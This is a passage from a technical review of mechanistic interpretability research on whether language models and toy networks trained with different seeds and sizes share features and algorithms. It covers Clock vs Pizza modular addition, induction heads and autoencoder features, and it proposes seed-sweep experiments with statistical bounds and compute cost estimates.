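A better test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both models. McCann applied the same autoencoder to both, so differences between autoencoder seeds could not affect the result. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers a real similarity, but at most layers more than half of the features still do not match well.

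The circuits matched less well than the reconstructions. In the two-layer model, McCann aligned the seeds and used the effect of removing each component from one seed to predict the effect in another. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models' behavior was nearly identical.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. Before any rotation was applied, the decoder directions of different seeds' autoencoders already matched closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction). If the models differed by a random rotation, even the best match among several thousand directions in a 512-dimensional space should usually have been below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same weights, the problem that Paulo and Belrose had identified. McCann instead treats the high similarity as genuine but misleading, because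 it ignores the encoder.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that small models with the same architecture share some features and have similarly arranged activations after a rotation. McCann leaves models with more than 10 billion parameters for future work. Models from different families often have residual streams of different widths, so a rotation alone could not align them.

### Whether agreement rises with scale

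If larger models were more alike than small ones, results from small models would understate universality. Trott found some evidence that they are, since the timing of previous-token heads was more similar between larger Pythia models. The strongest heads in larger models also attended more to the previous token. But larger models have more heads, so the highest score among them would tend to be higher by chance, much as deeper models have an advantage in Gröger's comparisons.

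Agreement between language and vision models about which items are neighbors increases with capability in the original set of 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend disappeared in a collection of a million items unless they enlarged the neighborhoods in proportion. When they measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, newer language models also agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted.

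Li, Guo and Andreas found that a model's size affected which algorithm it learned much less than its architecture and starting weights did. The lower overlap between autoencoders for Llama 3 8B does not show how model size affects agreement, because those autoencoders were also larger. There is therefore no general rule that agreement rises with scale, and the best evidence for an increase concerns broad relationships between inputs.

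### Which claims have the best support

Claims about a component's role have the strongest support. Induction heads recur across seeds, sizes and at least two data sets, and the circuits for the task they perform are consistent across three model families. Claims about when such components appear are also well supported within Pythia, but the timing may depend on training settings that the Pythia models share.

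There is good evidence that language models agree on how inputs relate to one another. The evidence that they share long lists of individual features is weaker, mainly because autoencoders do not reliably find the same list twice. The evidence for shared features is stronger in number embeddings, because researchers can measure their periods directly.

Claims about a head's exact position have the least support, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and even the layer can change with the seed.

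Whether language models learn the same algorithm depends on the task. Many models seem to learn the same solution for copying from earlier in the text, but for tracking permutations, the order of the training data can determine which algorithm a model learns. A researcher who finds an induction head in one language model can reasonably expect to find one in another, though not in the same place. They would need to check a state-tracking algorithm again even in a second training run of the same model.

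## Controlled experiments that could settle the question

Much of the evidence so far comes from networks that differed in several ways at once, or from too few training runs to show how often a mechanism varies. Four experiments could do better:

- a full sweep of hyperparameters on modular addition
- a ladder of tasks that leads from modular addition to ordinary text
- a comparison of many seeds at several model sizes
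- a test for Pizza's blind spots in pretrained language models

Nobody has published any of these four experiments in full. The comparison of seeds extends existing work on small open models. The other three are new proposals, although each borrows parts from published experiments. The experiments bear on three views: that mechanisms depend on hyperparameters (the diversity view), that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm (the one-algorithm view), and that symmetric tasks exaggerate diversity (the symmetry view).

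### How many seeds are enough

Suppose researchers train n networks that differ only in their seed, and all of them turn out to use the same algorithm. If a second algorithm appears in a share r of all possible runs, the chance of missing it every time is (1 - r)ⁿ. The largest r that has at least a 5% chance of escaping notice is

r = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

| Runs, all with the same algorithm | Possible share of a second algorithm |
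|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 9 | up to 28% |
| 25 | up to 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Fu and colleagues used two seeds for each of their addition experiments, and the Pythia study of previous-token heads used nine at each model size. Even if every seed in such a study gave the same result, a different result could still be fairly common among seeds that weren't tested.

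A single exception proves that a second algorithm exists but gives little information about how common it is. If it appears in one run out of nine, its true share could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 43% (one-sided 95% confidence limits). Researchers comparing two conditions would need about 62 runs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

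Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The estimates in the table are based on 300 billion tokens per run (as for the Pythia models), a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (about 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100), and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Parameters | GPU-days for one run | GPU-days for 59 runs | Cost of 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.7 | 43 | $2,000 |
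| 70 million | 3.6 | 215 | $10,000 |
| 410 million | 21 | 1,260 | $60,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 359 | 21,200 | $1 million |
| 12 billion | 625 | 36,900 | $1.8 million |

The real cost would be higher, especially for the smallest models, which use GPUs inefficiently. On the same assumptions, training 59 copies of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would cost about $8 billion. Establishing the 5% bound is therefore affordable for small models, possible for medium-sized ones, and too expensive for the largest.

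### A full sweep on modular addition

The sweep would train networks on addition modulo 59 with every combination of five attention rates (from 0 to 1), five widths (from 64 to 1,024) and four levels of weight decay. Using 59 seeds for each of the 100 combinations would produce 5,900 networks, about twice as many as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained.

Weight decay belongs in the sweep because the two main teams treated it differently. Zhong and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer and fixed weight decay at 2 in all their main experiments. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam with values of 0.0001 or less, and because the optimizers differ, the two settings aren't directly comparable. Zhong and colleagues also trained on 80% of the pairs, all in one batch, with 512 neurons at the standard width, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90%, in batches of 59, with 1,024 neurons.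 Any of these differences could help explain why the teams disagree about networks with learned attention.

The number of layers would be another useful factor to vary. Among Zhong's networks without attention, those with two hidden layers were generally more Pizza-like than those with only one hidden layer. But in one two-layer network, removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100%, so a single weighted sum could do the extra layer's work. This suggests that the extra layer changed which solution training found without making new solutions possible.

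The researchers would have to report every run, including those with non-circular embeddings and those that failed to learn the task. They would also have to fix their criteria before training. Zhong and colleagues put the line between Pizza and Clock at a distance irrelevance of 0.4 in their text but at 0.6 on their plots, so a network that scored between those values could be classified as either.

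Three interventions would replace the choice of a threshold as the main evidence:

1. Keep one circle at a time in the embeddings and record accuracy for each difference between the inputs. This shows whether the circle has blind spots.
2. Delete everything outside the disc from the first layer's preactivations and repeat the test. This shows whether the network depends on the small part of the signal that a disc can't carry.
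3. Fit the exponent s in the formula |cos(w(a-b)/2)|ˢ cos(w(a+b-c)) to each circle's logits. A value of 0 means Clock and a value of 1 means Pizza.

If the diversity view is right, values of s should cluster near 0 and near 1, and the proportion in each cluster should shift as attention rate and width change. The strongest support for this view would be finding both clusters at an attention rate of 1, the setting of ordinary transformers.

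If the one-algorithm view is right, networks with constant and learned attention should have similar values of s when their other settings match, and deleting everything outside the disc should do little harm to either. These interventions are a harder test than checking for approximate cosets, which McCracken and colleagues found in both kinds of network, because the two kinds could fail on different inputs.

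The symmetry view predicts that networks with the same settings will use different frequencies but have similar values of s. It doesn't predict how s depends on the settings. A smooth spread of values between 0 and 1 would be some evidence against both of the other views, since it would suggest neither a single algorithm nor two distinct ones.

With 100 combinations, about five of the 95% bounds could be too low by chance. Each combination would need 149 seeds for all 100 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence. Zhong's whole project took 226 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, an older chip, and the team expected a replication to need far fewer. Even the larger sweep should therefore be feasible.

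### A ladder of tasks

On the symmetry view, much of the diversity in toy networks comes from the task. Researchers could test this by changing the task in small steps while keeping the network the same. Fu and colleagues' 300-million-parameter transformer would suit this test because it can learn from both sums and text.

| Task | What the step changes |
|---|---|
| Addition modulo 997 | The starting point, with a prime modulus |
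| The same sums, with some numbers much more common | Breaks the multiplication symmetry without changing any answer |
| Addition modulo 961 (31 × 31) | A composite modulus that does not split into factors with no common divisor |
| Addition modulo 1,000 (8 × 125) | A modulus that does split in this way |
| Sums up to 999, with one token per number | Removes the wraparound |
| Nine-digit sums in three-digit chunks | Restores the wraparound and adds carries |
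| Nine-digit sums mixed into ordinary text | Gives numbers other uses |

The second task is the most important. It uses the same addition table as the first but samples some numbers more often, so renaming n as un now changes training. If this change alone made networks trained from different seeds learn the same frequencies, it would be direct evidence that symmetry causes the disagreement between them.

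For each task, researchers would compare every pair of runs to check whether the two networks have the same dominant periods, whether the same remainders are readable, and whether deleting a given period causes the same errors. On tasks with a prime modulus, they should also compare the networks after renaming the numbers to align their frequencies. Fifty-nine runs give 1,711 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so any confidence interval has to treat the run as the unit.

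Repeated measurements on one network cannot replace repeated training. Fu and colleagues averaged each readability score over 30 runs of the classifier, which reduces measurement noise but does not show what the network would have learned with another seed.

The ladder should also follow Fu's models in using the same table of numbers for the input embeddings and for the weights that produce the logits. For nine-digit sums, predicting each chunk of the answer therefore directly pushes the embeddings to become periodic. A model with separate tables might add just as well without such embeddings. Researchers could later vary whether the table is shared, as a separate factor.

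The symmetry view predicts that agreement on frequencies will be at chance level for addition modulo 997, will rise sharply with uneven sampling, and will be high in the models that also learn from text. The diversity view predicts that agreement will stay limited even with text, and will drop when the optimizer or architecture changes. The one-algorithm view predicts that networks will combine a few frequencies in the same way on every modular task, even if the modulus affects which frequencies they use. It predicts little about sums that never wrap around.

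Existing results count against the simplest version of the symmetry view. Fu's runs agreed on nine-digit sums but disagreed on sums up to 999, which have no multiplication symmetry. As Fu and colleagues point out, the training examples for those sums are the same whether read as addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so the task doesn't favor a particular period. If 59 seeds showed the same pattern, the best explanation would be that diversity depends on how tightly a task constrains the representation, and that symmetry is one of the things that can loosen the constraint.

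The ladder takes little compute. Fu's arithmetic models trained on 3 billion tokens and the text models on 10 billion. By the estimate above, 59 runs would take about 9 GPU-days for each arithmetic task and 31 GPU-days for each mixture with text.

### Many seeds at several sizes

Researchers can use existing models to begin testing whether diversity changes with scale. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Including the original models, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints and public training data.

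Other collections are smaller or less accessible. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes. Another team trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens but did not release the checkpoints. OLMo 2, an open model family with a different architecture and data, would help show whether a result holds outside Pythia.

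If all ten runs at one size use the same algorithm, the upper bound on how often a second one occurs is 26%. At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Leaving them out raises the bound to 31%. It would be better to report the results with and without these runs, because an unstable run might also learn a different mechanism.

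Each seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and the training sequences. The software shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so each run sees different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which algorithm a model learned for tracking permutations. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a model on every combination of eight sets of starting weights and eight data orders, for 64 runs. These runs would not be independent, so the 5% bound for 59 independent seeds would not apply.

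Choosing what to measure is also difficult because models this small may not add well enough for researchers to compare their addition circuits. Permutation tracking is a better candidate because small Pythia models have already learned two algorithms for it after further training. Researchers could take the ten models of one size and train each on this task with six new seeds. The six copies of each model should use the same algorithm if the pretraining seed determines it, and different ones if the later seed does. The 60 runs would still include only ten independent pretraining seeds.

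The diversity view predicts that the less common algorithm will remain at least as frequent in larger models, because they have more ways to perform a task. The symmetry view predicts that models of every size will show little diversity on tasks that occur in natural text and much more on permutations. The one-algorithm view predicts that models will look more alike when researchers compare whole groups of neurons rather than individual neurons or heads.

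Similar performance will not be enough to show that models have learned the same algorithm. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately in their answers. The median kappa between seeds was about 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. These differences in answers don't necessarily come from different algorithms.

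Some evidence suggests that small models can predict the behavior of larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints of each training run into five states based on statistics of their weights. States defined using models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters accounted for over 95% of the variation in final accuracy among runs with 410 million parameters. But there were only ten of these larger runs, and two had clearly failed. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, the states accounted for only 3% of the variation in results. The method may therefore detect failed training but explain little of the difference between successful runs.

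*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) combines checks across seeds and sizes in a design that other studies could copy. It examines how models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, first in Pythia-14M, then in other seeds of that model, and finally in Pythia-410M, where it repeats the full analysis. Across the Pythia-14M seeds, the ability developed in much the same way, but the layer containing the important attention heads varied. This design could show which parts of an explanation hold across seeds and which hold across sizes, although one larger model gives almost no information about variation at that size.

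### Pizza's blind spots in pretrained models

Nobody has established whether language models combine the circles in their number representations the way the Clock or Pizza algorithm would. For inputs a and b, Pizza's signal on a circle of period T has strength |cos(π(a-b)/T)|, so on the circle of period 10 it disappears when the inputs differ by 5, 15, 25 and so on.

Researchers can test this by holding the answer fixed and changing the inputs. When the fixed sum is odd, the difference between the inputs is always odd, so it can reach the blind spot.

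| Difference | Pizza's strength at period 10 | Pairs that add to 99 | Pairs that add to 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 50 + 49 | 49 + 48 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 51 + 48 | 50 + 47 |
| 5 | 0 | 52 + 47 | 51 + 46 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 53 + 46 | 52 + 45 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 54 + 45 | 53 + 44 |

All the inputs in a column have similar sizes, so size alone is unlikely to make the signal fall and then rise again. Token frequency is a bigger problem, because round numbers are especially common in text. For the sum 99, the round numbers 50 and 45 appear where Pizza's signal is strongest, so a model that simply handled common numbers better could appear to use Pizza. For the sum 97, the same numbers appear at differences of 3 and 7, and for 95 they form the pair at the blind spot, so combining many sums separates the two explanations. A statistical model should also adjust for carries, which occur in 49 + 48 but in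 none of the pairs that add to 99.

The researchers should measure the part of the logits that repeats every 10 numbers, as well as the correct answer's total logit, because other circles can hide a blind spot in the period-10 circle. For example, 52 and 47 are opposite each other on a circle of period 10 but occupy the same point on one of period 5. A model could use the second circle to compensate for the first one's blind spot, as accompanying pizzas do in Zhong's networks. An intervention that keeps only the period-10 part of the input representations would remove this backup. The analysis must also include sums that the model gets wrong, because excluding them could remove the failures that Pizza predicts.

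Fu's model trained on randomly replaced numbers is a good negative control because it has the usual spectral peaks but no readable remainders. If the method finds Pizza's pattern in this model before it has learned to add, the pattern is an artifact.

Clock predicts no dependence on a - b at period 10. A collection of rules might fail on particular pairs of last digits, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a smooth dip at 5. For the larger debate, comparing models matters more than the result for any one of them. The diversity view predicts the dip in some models but not in others. The one-algorithm view, at least in Moisescu-Pareja's version, predicts some dip in all of them, because that team found that neurons in networks with learned attention also respond less as the inputs move apart. The symmetry view predicts that models trained on similar text will either all show the dip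 or all lack it. A dip in every model would therefore be consistent with both the one-algorithm view and the symmetry view.

This experiment requires no new training. Of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 fall at a blind spot of the period-10 circle, so the result for a single model could be very precise, but it would still be evidence about only one training run.

### From toy models to large ones

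Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare widely studied networks to the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Ideally, such a network would be open, inexpensive to use and representative of many other systems, with public training data and versions trained from several random seeds. They note that commonly used networks, including transformers trained on modular addition, meet only some of these criteria. PolyPythias comes closer to meeting them all, although its largest models have only 410 million parameters.

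Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on small toy models, or on selected tasks in larger ones, may produce methods that fail in settings that matter for safety. They recommend treating an explanation as a hypothesis and checking whether it predicts the effects of interventions and unusual failures. A stricter test is to replace part of the network with a component built by hand from the explanation. In GPT-J, for example, researchers could replace the layers that combine the two numbers with a hand-built version of the Clock or Pizza algorithm, and see which one reproduces both the model's correct answers and its mistakes.

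Researchers also need to check the tests. They can convert a simple program into a network's weights, or train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, and then measure how often a test identifies that algorithm correctly. If a test detects a second algorithm in only 80% of the networks that use it, 59 runs without a detection give an upper bound of 6.2% on how often that algorithm occurs, instead of 5%, and researchers would need 74 runs to get below 5%.

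Exact interventions take a lot of compute in large models because each one requires another run of the model. Testing each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads on all 10,000 sums would take about 4.5 million runs. Sharkey and colleagues report that faster approximations, based on how sensitive the output is to each component, work well in practice but can be poor in theory. These approximations are likely to be inaccurate at the Pizza algorithm's blind spots, because Pizza relies on absolute values, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. Researchers could use the approximations to choose which components to study, but should confirm the results with exact interventions.

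In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott points out that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers train them for their own purposes. More seeds would not solve this problem. The 5% bound from 59 runs applies only to further runs of the same training procedure, not to a model with another architecture or the same architecture trained on different data.

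Trott calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions, which would probably require cooperation between institutions. The longer-term aim is to classify models so that researchers can predict which pairs will share a mechanism, and in what respect. Researchers could start testing such predictions now by publishing them before they examine the second model in a pair.
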